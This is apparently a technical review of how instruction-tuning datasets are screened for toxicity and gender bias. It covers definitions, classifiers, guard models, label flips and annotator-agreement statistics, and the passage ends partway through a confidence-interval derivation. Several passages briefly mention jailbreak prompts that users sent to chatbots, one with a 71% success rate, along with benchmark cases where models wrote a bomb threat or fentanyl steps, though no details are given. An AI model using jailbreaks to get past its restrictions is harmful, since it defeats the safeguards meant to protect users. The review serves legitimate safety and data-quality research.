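# Screening instruction-tuning data for toxicity and gender bias: definitions, disagreeing labels and the effects of filtering

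## What is screened, and how a label reaches the trained model

An instruction-tuning dataset is a collection of requests paired with responses. Developers use it to turn a pretrained language model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that answers what a user asks. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes this training as the middle step in building a chatbot, after pretraining on a large body of text and before an optional round of training on human preferences. Language models now write many of the responses in these datasets, and the model being trained learns to imitate them, including any insults or stereotypes about women they contain. Dataset makers therefore often screen the responses first, labeling each one against a stated criterion and then keeping, rewriting or removing it.

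Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) formally describe the data in *Self-Instruct*. An instruction $I$ defines a task in ordinary language, and each task has one or more instances, which are pairs of an input $X$ and an output $Y$. The model should produce $Y$ when it receives $I$ and $X$. The input can be empty, as with the instruction "write an essay about school safety". The prompt is $I$ together with $X$, and the response is $Y$. The label applies to the response.

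### How models came to write the responses

Early instruction data was written by people, which was expensive, and Wang and colleagues argued that human writers mostly produced tasks already popular in language-processing research. They had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, write the data instead. Starting from 175 tasks of their own, they showed the model eight instructions at a time (six from people, two from its own earlier output) and prompted it for new ones, then prompted it again for inputs and outputs. They kept a new instruction only if its word overlap with every existing instruction was below a set limit. Other filters removed duplicates, unusually long or short instructions, and tasks involving images. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances.

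None of the paper's filters screens for toxicity or bias. They were also fairly loose on quality. One author checked 200 instances and judged 58% of the outputs correct and acceptable. Training on this data still improved GPT-3 a great deal, which is why the method spread. Wang and colleagues worried that the method might amplify stereotypes or slurs about gender and race.

A few months later, a Stanford group used the same method with a stronger generating model. For *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues bought 52,000 responses from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for under $500 and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them. Their announcement lists toxicity and stereotypes among the model's known failings. It describes a content filter for the public demo but mentions none for the training responses. The group later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content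 filters".

Datasets have since grown a great deal. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, uses Alpaca as its example of a growing trend and notes that synthetic data makes it harder to trace where a dataset's content came from. The fine-tuning set for the 7B reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025) has about 2.27 million examples, and two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses. The published list of filters covers licences, unfinished reasoning, wrong answers, mentions of other developers, repetition, Chinese political values and irrelevant topics, but not toxicity or gender bias. For *UPDESH* (2025), Chitale, Gumma and colleagues generated 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages and English, and filtered them automatically for wrong language and repetition. They checked only a sample for toxicity. Such an audit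 can show a developer how bad the data is, but it doesn't remove the bad responses.

### One response on its way into a model

Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,002 pairs that reuses Alpaca's prompts with responses from GPT-4, contains the prompt "Generate an insult using alliteration". *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of ChatGPT's answer to this prompt, which includes the phrase "bumbling, blundering, blithering buffoon".

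Zhang and colleagues ran the whole dataset through Perspective API, which returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and the model's response to this prompt scored above 0.5. A developer could then delete the pair, keep it because the user asked for an insult, or replace the response with a milder one. Deletion is the simplest option but may not be the best. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for preserving a model's safety training during fine-tuning, reports better safety from revising unsafe responses to harmful requests than from dropping them.

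If the pair survives, it enters fine-tuning. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the response. The pair's loss is

$$\ell(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to each token after the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss smaller, so the model becomes more likely to produce this response to this prompt. The prompt's own tokens have no term in the sum. Wang and colleagues set their weight to zero, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) likewise sums over output tokens only. A rude prompt with a polite answer therefore trains the model on the polite answer. The label itself never enters the formula. It matters only through the decision, which settles whether the pair contributes to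 the sum and with what text.

The weight of a response that passes the screen depends on how the developer averages the training loss. The first fine-tuning stage of *Nemotron 3 Super* averages over all output tokens in a batch, so a 1,000-token story has ten times the weight of a 100-token answer. The second stage averages within each conversation first, so the two count equally. Screens usually report the share of responses flagged, which under the first method understates the flagged responses' weight in training if they are mostly long stories.

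NVIDIA's pipeline has more steps before the label is applied. For the safety data, the developers collect harmful prompts and add synthetic ones, some of them meant to draw out demographic bias. For each prompt they infer a response policy, such as refusing with a short explanation or answering only the harmless part. A model writes a reasoning trace and then the response, and a content-moderation classifier removes whatever it flags as unsafe. NVIDIA describes using this classifier on the safety data. The financial and coding data go through other filters, mostly for correctness and format.

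### Who or what assigns the label

An annotator is a person who reads a response and labels it following written guidelines. For example, Chitale and colleagues had native speakers rate sampled responses in five Indian languages.

A toxicity classifier is a model trained only to score text for toxicity. Detoxify is one that anybody can download. Perspective API is the best known, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, with no help for users who need to migrate, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

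A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a list of harms. The training set for *DT-Guard* (2026) has 811,897 labeled examples, a little over half of them prompts. In 5.5% of the full set, the label is a third option, "borderline".

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with a rubric in its prompt. Chitale and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same rubrics that their human annotators used, including a toxicity check for dialogues.

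### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Turning a classifier's score into a label requires a threshold above which a response counts as flagged. Zhang and colleagues flagged responses that scored above 0.5 on Perspective. Zhao and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.1 on Detoxify after initial experiments. The two thresholds aren't comparable because each model has its own scale.

To say how well a screen works, one needs a reference label for each response, usually a careful human judgement. Relative to that reference, a false positive is an acceptable response that the screen flags, and a false negative is an unacceptable one that it misses. Here are invented counts for a dataset of 10,000 responses, of which 100 are unacceptable:

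| | Unacceptable by the reference | Acceptable by the reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 (false positives) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 9,830 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are unacceptable, here 80/150, or 53%. Recall is the share of unacceptable responses that the screen flags, here 80/100, or 80%. Lowering the threshold flags more responses, so recall rises or stays the same, and precision usually falls.

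Precision also depends on the base rate, the true share of unacceptable responses. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 responses were unacceptable and the screen made errors at the same rates as before. It would catch 8 of them and flag about 71 acceptable responses, for a precision of roughly 10%. A developer who deleted everything it flagged would lose about nine acceptable responses for every unacceptable one removed.

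Recall is harder to measure because the misses are among thousands of unflagged responses that nobody has read. One easy check is to run a second tool. Zhao and colleagues did this on about a million conversations between ChatGPT and the public. Detoxify flagged 3.91% of the chatbot's turns and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.18%, but only 2.50% were flagged by both. The researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged and found most of the flags correct, which means each tool missed a good deal on its own.

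### Where unwanted responses come from

Some users ask chatbots for toxic responses. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.18% of chatbot turns in WildChat, where anonymous members of the public wrote the prompts, but only 0.02% of responses in Alpaca, where a model wrote nearly all of them. Most of the toxic user turns in WildChat were sexual. Some users pasted in jailbreaks, prompts that circulate online for getting around a chatbot's restrictions, and the most successful of seven common ones produced a flagged response 71% of the time. The same tool flagged 3.2% of chatbot turns in *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection of public conversations. *ShareChat* also finds that more toxic users got more toxic responses on every platform it measured. Developers reuse these prompts in current datasets. *Olmo 3* takes about 83,000 from WildChat, though it has DeepSeek R1 write new responses to them.

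The 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that responses need to be screened as well as prompts. Across Alpaca-GPT4, the correlation between a prompt's toxicity score and its response's score was only 0.335, and they concluded that the prompt's score does not reliably predict the response's.

Their study is still a useful look at ordinary instruction-tuning prompts, although its models are long out of date. Average scores were low for every type of task. Creative writing scored highest, at 0.036, twice the figure for coding questions. It was also the largest category, with 18,213 prompts, and it made up 62% of a separate sample of English WildChat conversations. Of the 52,002 responses, 13 scored above 0.5, and the researchers found two groups among them. Some answered prompts that asked for abuse outright, like the one about alliteration. Others answered questions about language that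 happened to involve a rude word, such as "Suggest a word to replace stupid", and many people would call a flag on the answer to that one a false positive.

The insults were easy to reproduce. The researchers wrote 20 variants of the alliteration prompt, and GPT-4's responses averaged 0.478. The older GPT-3.5 averaged 0.334, mainly because it sometimes declined. When asked to insult an identifiable group, such as gay people, ChatGPT refused.

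Role-play had a smaller effect on toxicity than earlier work had suggested. The researchers chose the five roles from another dataset, GPTeacher, whose original prompts had led to the most toxic responses, and gave GPT-4 those roles with ten random Alpaca-GPT4 prompts. The responses had an average toxicity score of 0.192, compared with 0.104 without a role. With their original prompts, the same five roles averaged 0.722. That figure is high partly because the researchers chose the roles for their toxic responses, but the gap still suggests that the prompt was the main cause.

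The study's figure of 13 comes from Perspective alone, with no human reference labels, so nobody knows how many of the other 51,989 responses a person would have objected to. Relying on Perspective also makes it unclear whether the model behaves differently in German and English. On the insult prompts, German responses averaged 0.602 and English ones 0.406, but after translation back into English the averages were 0.395 and 0.387. Either the translation softened the German or Perspective scores German text more harshly, and the study's data don't settle which.

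Gender stereotypes can enter the data even when the prompt asks for nothing objectionable and the response contains no rude words. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that in sentences models had written for a dataset on logical inference, words for women tended to appear with ovens, sewing, babies and clothing, and words for men with fighting, physical effort and work. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, found stereotyped portrayals of those groups in models' creative writing. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), a study of about 150,000 model-written children's stories, measured more gender bias when the prompt was neutral than when it mentioned a stereotypical trait. Less expectedly, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026)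 found that a base model writing short biographies of workers made them women more often than US labour statistics would predict, in nearly all of 84 occupations. Such bias is hard to detect with a screen that labels one response at a time, because it appears only in the count across many biographies, none of which is wrong on its own.

Anyone building a screen has to decide what counts as toxic or biased, who judges whether a response meets that standard, and what happens to the responses that do. All three choices affect the alliterative insult, which is abusive but is also exactly what the user requested. Perspective scores the response alone and puts it above 0.5, while an annotator who can read the prompt might accept it. If the developer deletes the response, the model loses an example of how to handle such a request, whereas rewriting it would give the model a different example.

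## Deciding what counts as a toxic response

Whether the phrase "bumbling, blundering, blithering buffoon" is toxic depends on the definition. It probably qualifies under Perspective's definition, which is mainly about rudeness. Hate speech is a narrower category. Hartmann and colleagues use the term for speech that targets people for protected characteristics such as race or religion, which this phrase does not do. The lists of unsafe content that guard models apply mostly concern what a response would help someone do, so they often exclude plain insults. They do cover a polite recipe for fentanyl, even though it is neither rude nor hateful.

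Researchers often blur the categories of abusive, offensive, toxic and uncivil comments. Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues compared how 23 papers define these four terms and found heavy overlap (*Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*). In *From Hate Speech to Toxicity*, Bortone and Pasta (2026) trace the category of toxicity mainly to computational research, content moderation and platform policy, where people use it to describe and measure harmful communication in general.

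Treating the terms as interchangeable affects results. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who study hate speech or chatbot safety but measure Perspective's toxicity score, without mentioning the difference. One study they cite compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human labels for political incivility. No threshold gave an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) above 0.33.

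### Perspective's "and" and "or"

Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective, calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of the conversation. Write $R$ for the condition that a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and $L$ for the condition that it is likely to make people leave. The published definition requires both:

$$T_{\text{published}} = R \land L$$

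According to Hartmann and colleagues, however, Jigsaw's annotation scheme lets an annotator apply the label for either reason alone:

$$T_{\text{annotated}} = R \lor L$$

The annotation rule covers every comment that meets the published rule, and some that don't. These include teasing between friends, which is rude but wouldn't make anyone leave the discussion, and a calm but graphic account of a car crash, which isn't rude but would make some readers leave. Perspective was trained on labels made under the annotation rule, so even a perfectly trained model would flag some text that doesn't meet the published rule its users read.

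It is hard to say how much difference this makes, partly because the wording varies. *Exploring the Impact of Rater Identity on Toxicity Annotation* (Goyal et al., 2022) gave raters the published sentence, with both conditions in it, as a single question with answers from "very toxic" to "not toxic". A rater could answer without checking each condition, and the data would not show whether they had checked both. In the version in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Use of the Words Health and Toxicity in Content Moderation*, the comment "may make you leave a discussion". This wording is about the rater's own reaction, and "may" sets a lower bar than "likely".

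There is also evidence against the idea that toxicity drives people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there and the amount they read. Observational research found that hostility toward an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter, and that toxic Twitter conversations tended to have larger and deeper reply trees. The experiment is the most convincing evidence because it shows cause and effect. Still, these findings don't rule out that some of the people under attack leave even as average use rises. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same text repels some readers and engages others, which makes its effect on readers a poor basis for labeling it.

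Condition $L$ suits generated responses poorly anyway, because a response usually has one reader, who asked for it, and there is no discussion for anyone else to leave. A developer could drop $L$ and keep $R$, but *Redefining Toxicity* (2025) objects that people disagree too much about what is "rude" or "disrespectful" for the definition to settle whether even a phrase like "I don't like you" is toxic. A rubric that keeps those words needs examples of responses that count as rude or disrespectful and responses that don't.

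### Offensive language, group bias and lists of harms

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TOXICCHAT*, labeled real prompts that people had sent to the chatbot Vicuna. They took their definition of toxicity from work by Zampieri and colleagues on offensive language in tweets. It covers direct or veiled insults, threats and profanity, including swearing at nobody in particular. During labeling they also found jailbreaks, which try to get the chatbot to produce offensive content. They counted jailbreaks as toxic, even those that looked harmless, and gave them an extra label.

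Perspective also supplied many of the dataset's non-toxic labels, although it uses a different definition of toxicity. To save work, Lin and colleagues treated prompts that scored below about 0.04 on Perspective as non-toxic, so human annotators didn't have to review 4,668 of the first 7,599 prompts. They estimated from a trial set that this rule missed only 1 of 48 toxic prompts, which is a small loss for the work saved.

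The French company PleIAs took another approach with ToxicCommons, a dataset that the developers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, later used. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, built it for screening pretraining data, much of it from old books and newspapers. They score each text from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

- bias about race or origin, including immigration status
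- bias about gender or sexuality, including sexual harassment
- religious bias
- bias about physical or mental ability
- violence and abuse

A text scores 0 if it mentions a stereotype or a violent act objectively, and 1 if it only implies a biased belief or a violent suggestion. A clear statement of bias without much aggression scores 2. The top score is for text that openly promotes hatred, calls for violence or presents stereotypes persuasively.

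The human annotators disregarded slurs and offensive words, because Arnett and colleagues wanted to detect implicit bias without being too sensitive to vocabulary. For example, in one set of historical newspapers in their data, "bitch" appeared often and always referred to female dogs or other animals. The buffoon insult scores 0 on all five dimensions. These include "violence and abuse", but *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes the classifier trained on these labels, lists only graphic violence, threats and incitement under that heading.

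A labeler may not follow a written definition. Arnett and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.1 apply the scale to two million texts and found that the model was very sensitive to any description of violent events, even though the scale gives an objective description a 0.

Safety datasets use longer lists of harm categories. BeaverTails, a collection of question-and-answer pairs for safety training, has 14. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) note in *CourtGuard* that some of these categories are broad and subjective, such as controversial political topics and unethical but non-violent behavior. BeaverTails annotators judge the question and answer together, so a pair with a harmful question can still be labelled safe if the answer neutralizes the risk. WildGuard, which is both a dataset and a guard model, uses separate labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response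 is harmful, and whether the model refused.

MLCommons is a non-profit whose safety working group includes companies, academics and civil society. Suleymanov and colleagues condense its policy into 12 headings. Most of them have little to do with tone, including those on violent crime, weapons, fraud, defamation, copyright, privacy and self-harm. The "Hate and harassment" heading covers attacks on people for protected traits, but the policy allows hostility toward groups without such protection.

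Two lists can share a heading and still lead to different labels. In the version of Llama Guard 4's list that Suleymanov and colleagues used, a model should not give professional medical, legal or financial advice at all. The condensed MLCommons policy allows such advice if the response includes a clear disclaimer.

### Choices a rubric has to settle

Perspective scores a piece of text without its context. "Yes, they usually are" is harmless on its own but hateful as an answer to "Are immigrants criminals?" Perspective can also score a harmless response as toxic, such as an answer to a request for a word to replace "stupid". In *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations*, annotators judged a higher proportion of social media comments toxic when they could see the context. For chatbot responses, seeing the prompt might instead lower the proportion, since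 a prompt can excuse a rude word as easily as it can make a bland one offensive.

Another reason to show the labeler the prompt is that the model learns from the prompt and response together. The condensed MLCommons policy sensibly bases the label on the response and uses the prompt only as context, so a polite refusal isn't labeled toxic just because the request was abusive.

Any screen that reacts to words has trouble with quotation. A response may explain what a slur means, translate an insult or summarize a racist speech for a history student. Counterspeech, which argues against hateful claims, often has to repeat them, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective tends to label it hateful. A rubric can include a criterion for whether the response endorses what it repeats. The condensed MLCommons policy makes this distinction by defining "describe" as narrating or reporting without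 enabling or endorsing, and "endorse" as approving or praising harmful behavior.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group have taken over for their own use, are harder to judge, and Perspective flags them too often. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking, which a text-only label leaves out. A language model doesn't belong to any of the groups, but a user may ask it for dialogue between two gay friends or for help with a message in the user's own voice. In those cases it makes more sense to judge the slur by the speaker in the text than by the model that wrote it. If the prompt doesn't identify the speaker, the rubric should at least let an annotator mark the case as unclear.

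How a policy treats fiction matters a lot for instruction data, where creative writing is common. Under the condensed MLCommons policy, characters may do bad things if this serves the story and doesn't encourage real-world harm. Under the much stricter instructions for CourtGuard's own judge, the judge must give no weight to words like "fictional" or "hypothetical".

In one case from the CourtGuard paper, a user asked for a convincing bomb threat in the voice of the person who had planted the bomb, and the model wrote one. HarmBench, a benchmark of attempts to get harmful output from models, had labeled the response safe, and Suleymanov and colleagues changed the label to unsafe. They seem right, because somebody could send the threat as it stands, unlike a threat in the middle of a thriller chapter. Whether the text would work outside the story is probably a better test than whether the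 prompt mentions a character.

Perspective's published definition counts consensual sexual content as toxic only if it is also rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and the only sexual content the PleIAs dimensions cover is harassment. The MLCommons policy counts erotic writing as a violation even when everyone in it consents, but allows clinical references and non-graphic mentions. A developer may have good reasons to keep erotica out of a general-purpose assistant's training data, but a separate label is better because erotica can otherwise account for much of a dataset's "toxicity", as it did among the user turns in WildChat.

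Finally, a rubric has to cover polite text that helps someone do harm. In another HarmBench case, a user who claimed to be a researcher asked how fentanyl is made, and the response described the precursors and steps in neutral chemical language. A definition based on rudeness would miss this response. The MLCommons policy covers it with the word "enable", which means giving instructions or information beyond common knowledge. Labelers have to read such responses to the end, since some open with a refusal and then give the instructions.

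### Why labels flip under another policy

Suleymanov and colleagues measured how often labels change when the policy changes. In their system, one language-model agent argues that a response breaches the MLCommons or OpenAI policies, another defends the response, and a third decides. When the system's verdict contradicted a dataset's own label, the researchers changed the label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system's reasoning. They changed 39 labels (14.44%) in a sample of 270 ToxicChat conversations. The rate for BeaverTails was 14.67%.

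They give three main reasons for the ToxicChat flips:

- Some conversations had an empty response. An empty response can't help anyone do harm, so it is safe under a policy that judges responses, however toxic the prompt was.
- ToxicChat has separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaking, and the researchers had to merge them into one verdict of safe or unsafe. A jailbreak that the chatbot refused is a toxic prompt with a safe response.
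- Some conversations contained borderline erotica or harassment, where the policies set different thresholds.

Only the erotica and harassment cases are disagreements about what is acceptable. The empty responses and refusals flipped because ToxicChat's labels describe the prompt rather than the response. A developer who used those labels to test a response screen would count some of the screen's correct decisions as errors.

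Some BeaverTails labels changed from unsafe to safe. One of those responses gave statistics on the sex and race of American taxi drivers, and another described foxglove and mentioned that it can be poisonous. The original unsafe labels look more like ordinary mistakes, or annotators' reactions to a sensitive topic, than the result of a different policy.

The flip rates are not error rates. Suleymanov and colleagues sometimes call the changed labels "noise", but they also write that a flip doesn't imply the original benchmark was wrong. The auditors reviewed only cases where CourtGuard disagreed with the label, and they could see its reasoning, which may have swayed them. One version of CourtGuard went from 72% to 86% accuracy on ToxicChat after the audit, but that is roughly what one would expect when labels change only toward its verdicts. WildGuard, which had no part in choosing the changes,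 also became more accurate, rising from 66% to 77%. This is better evidence for the new labels, because it shows that the changes don't just reflect CourtGuard's quirks.

### One mild response under four definitions

Suppose a user asks a model for a text message that will get their brother out running, and adds that the brother says his knee hurts. The model writes, "Get up, you lazy sod. A sore knee is nothing, just run on it." The example and the labels below are invented, and the labels apply each definition as literally as possible.

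| Definition | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, as published | Not toxic | It is rude, but a brother is unlikely to stop talking over it |
| Perspective, as annotated | Toxic | Rudeness is enough |
| PleIAs | 0 on all five dimensions | It shows no bias against a group and no violence |
| MLCommons, condensed | Violating | It gives health advice without a disclaimer |

The offensive-language definition behind ToxicChat would also produce a toxic label, because the message contains an insult.

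A careful labeler could dispute some of these. If the labeler doesn't see the prompt, the chatbot seems to be insulting its own user. That user might well leave, so the response would be toxic under the published definition as well. Under the MLCommons policy, labelers should assume good intent in ambiguous cases, so they might dismiss the remark about the knee as a joke.

The two flags are unrelated. Deleting "you lazy sod" would probably make the message pass Perspective's annotation rule, but the bad advice about the knee would remain. Adding a line about seeing a doctor would fix the MLCommons violation but leave the insult. A developer who sees only the word "flagged" can't tell which edit to make.

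### Broad and narrow definitions

The main argument for a broad definition is that nobody can list every kind of unpleasant response in advance. Bortone and Pasta argue that online hatred now goes beyond direct insult and explicit incitement, and mixes with harassment and disinformation. A screen for hate speech alone would let much of that through. One broad question is also quicker to answer than a dozen narrow ones, which matters when people have to read thousands of responses. And a developer can review responses that a broad screen flags by mistake, whereas those that a narrow screen misses go straight into training.

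Raters may agree more when the definition is narrow. Goyal and colleagues had African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group label the same 25,500 news comments. The average toxicity ratings of the African American and control groups differed by at least one point on 12.4% of comments. The figure was 8.5% for insults, 5.7% for identity attacks, and under 1% each for threats and profanity. The gaps between the LGBTQ and control groups were similar. The comparison is imperfect because the toxicity scale had four points and the others had three. Threats may also be so rare that raters mostly agreed there weren't any. Even so, raters would probably agree more on whether a comment contains a swear word than on whether it is unreasonable.

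A broad definition also catches harmless text, as the foxglove response shows. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that a system that follows its policy exactly will over-censor if the policy is too broad.

For instruction data, it is probably best to record several narrow labels and combine them afterward. Insults, attacks on a group, sexual content and help with harm would be a reasonable start. A developer who wants a broad screen can flag any response with at least one label, whereas splitting a single "toxic" label into its parts means reading everything again. The number of labels should stay small, though. Suleymanov and colleagues found that PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, has overlapping categories for economic crime and white-collar crime, which makes fraud cases ambiguous.

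Some guard models now accept the policy as part of their prompt, which makes it easier to try different definitions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. Developers should therefore store the exact wording of the policy with the labels and record whether the labeler saw the user's prompt.

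## Measuring agreement when toxic responses are rare

Two people may apply the same policy differently, even if it is carefully worded. The usual check is to have both label the same responses and compare their labels. High agreement is easy to misread when nearly all the responses are acceptable, as they are in most instruction-tuning data, because two annotators who approve everything will agree perfectly without showing that they can recognize a toxic response.

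### Four measures on one example

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 responses and each flags 20. They might have 10 flags in common, or none.

| | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flags in common | 10 | 10 | 10 | 970 |
| No flags in common | 0 | 20 | 20 | 960 |

Call these four counts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and their total $N$. Raw agreement is

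$$P_o = \frac{a + d}{N}$$

This is 98% with 10 flags in common and still 96% with none.

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement $P_e$ that the annotators would reach if each kept their own flagging rate but picked responses at random. With flagging rates $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Both rates are 0.02 here, so $P_e = 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.9608$. With 10 flags in common, kappa is $(0.98 - 0.9608)/0.0392$, or 0.49. With none in common, kappa is about −0.02, which means slightly less agreement than random picking would give.

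Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For two labels, $D_o$ is the share of label pairs on the same response that differ, and $D_e$ is the share that would differ if pairs were drawn at random from all the labels pooled together. With $n$ labels in total, $n_1$ of them flags, $D_e = 2n_1(n - n_1)/(n(n-1))$. The example has 40 flags among 2,000 labels, so $D_e$ is 0.0392 and alpha comes to 0.49 and −0.02, the same as kappa. Alpha is more convenient when thirty people each label part of a dataset, because it allows any number of annotators and missing labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, rates alpha as less sensitive to imbalance than kappa, but in this example imbalance affects both equally.

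Randolph's kappa fixes chance agreement at $1/k$ for $k$ possible labels, whatever the annotators' flagging rates:

$$\kappa_R = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

With two labels, this equals $2P_o - 1$. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as Cohen's kappa but replaces $P_e$ with $2\pi(1 - \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average of the two flagging rates.

| Measure | 10 flags in common | No flags in common |
|---|---|---|
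| Raw agreement | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Researchers often recommend Randolph's kappa and AC1 for imbalanced labels, but both can be high even when annotators never flagged the same response. Randolph's kappa is a linear rescaling of raw agreement. AC1 approaches raw agreement as flags become rarer, because its chance term shrinks toward zero.

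### The kappa paradox

High raw agreement with a low kappa is a common result known as the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest avoiding it by always using AC1. In one of their examples, three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomized individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88.

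Zec and colleagues' own counts seem to support the kappa, which they consider misleading. One evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it for four and six trials. The evaluators agreed on 84% of the 57 trials, which leaves nine in dispute, so those two can both have chosen "community" for only one trial. The three evaluators' lists of community trials were therefore very different, which fits a kappa of 0.04 much better than an AC1 of 0.88.

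*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in social media commentary, reports a kappa of 0.000 for subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label. It attributes this to the paradox and cites AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. But when one annotator never varies, raw agreement always equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero whatever the other annotator does. The labels contain no evidence on whether the unvarying annotator would recognize the rarer category, and switching to AC1 doesn't add any.

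A better argument against kappa is that it depends on how common toxic responses are, even when the annotators' skill stays the same, so a lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean worse annotators. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of toxic responses and wrongly flag 2% of acceptable ones, and their errors are independent. If half the responses are toxic, they agree on 89% and kappa is 0.78. If only 2% are toxic, they agree on 96% and kappa is 0.42.

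Still, the fall in kappa reflects a real drop in how often the annotators flag the same responses. When half the responses are toxic, each annotator also flags 88% of the responses the other flags. When only 2% are toxic, this falls to 44%, because about half the flags are now on acceptable responses. A developer who deleted everything one annotator flagged would therefore lose about as many acceptable responses as toxic ones.

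The choice of measure can also change how much annotators appear to agree. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time, and the same answers had a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, the kappa counts as "moderate" and the AC1 as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the scale's bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable and that the bands shouldn't be applied to AC1.

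Raw agreement can be fairly high even when kappa is below zero. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, Hou (2024) had two trained annotators relabel 400 tweets from an older dataset of offensive language. They matched the original labels on 75% and 77% of the tweets, but the kappas were −0.09 and −0.04. The sample contained many offensive tweets, so the acceptable ones were probably the rare class here. Hou also reports negative AC1 values for these comparisons, which must be a mistake because Gwet's formula can't give less than 0.5 when raw agreement is 75%.

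*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement together because its labels are skewed. This is sensible, but publishing the four counts is even better because readers can calculate any of these measures from them. The counts also give the share of flags in common, $2a/(2a + b + c)$, which is 50% in the first version of the example and zero in the second. James also recommends reporting confidence intervals. The kappa of 0.49 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, even with 1,000 labeled responses, because it depends mostly on the 30 that at least one annotator flagged.

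### UPDESH and one flag in 500

Chitale and colleagues checked the quality of UPDESH using 2,000 examples from its generative part, which includes stories, dialogues and answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. The sample had 100 examples from each of four task groups in each of five languages: Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi. Native speakers and GPT-4o rated the examples from 0 to 2 on several criteria. GPT-4o agreed with the native speakers 96–98% of the time on toxicity, but only 45–60% on criteria such as fluency and keeping to a persona. Chitale and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4o is more reliable on objective criteria like toxicity.

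A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o may have marked many examples down for fluency and few for toxicity. The native speakers gave nearly everything a 2, and when one rater's scores hardly vary, raw agreement mostly measures how often the other rater gives the same score. Chitale and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts were benign and that toxic examples should be rare or absent. If so, the ratings are a poor test of whether GPT-4o can recognize a toxic example.

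Across all criteria, including repetition and narrative coherence, only 27 of the 10,000 human ratings were zeros. The toxicity check applied only to the 500 dialogues, so about 500 of the ratings concern toxicity. A separate criterion for reasoning tasks combines harmful stereotypes with cultural relevance.

Chitale and colleagues also report a manual evaluation of 500 samples in which annotators flagged one, or 0.2%, for problematic content. A confidence interval shows how much this leaves open. The exact 95% interval runs from a base rate $p_L$, at which one or more flags would have a probability of only 2.5%, to a base rate $p_U$, at which one or fewer would:

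$$1 - (1 - p_L)^{500} = 0.025$$

$$(1 - p_U)^{500} + 500\,p_U(1 - p_U)^{499} = 0.025$$

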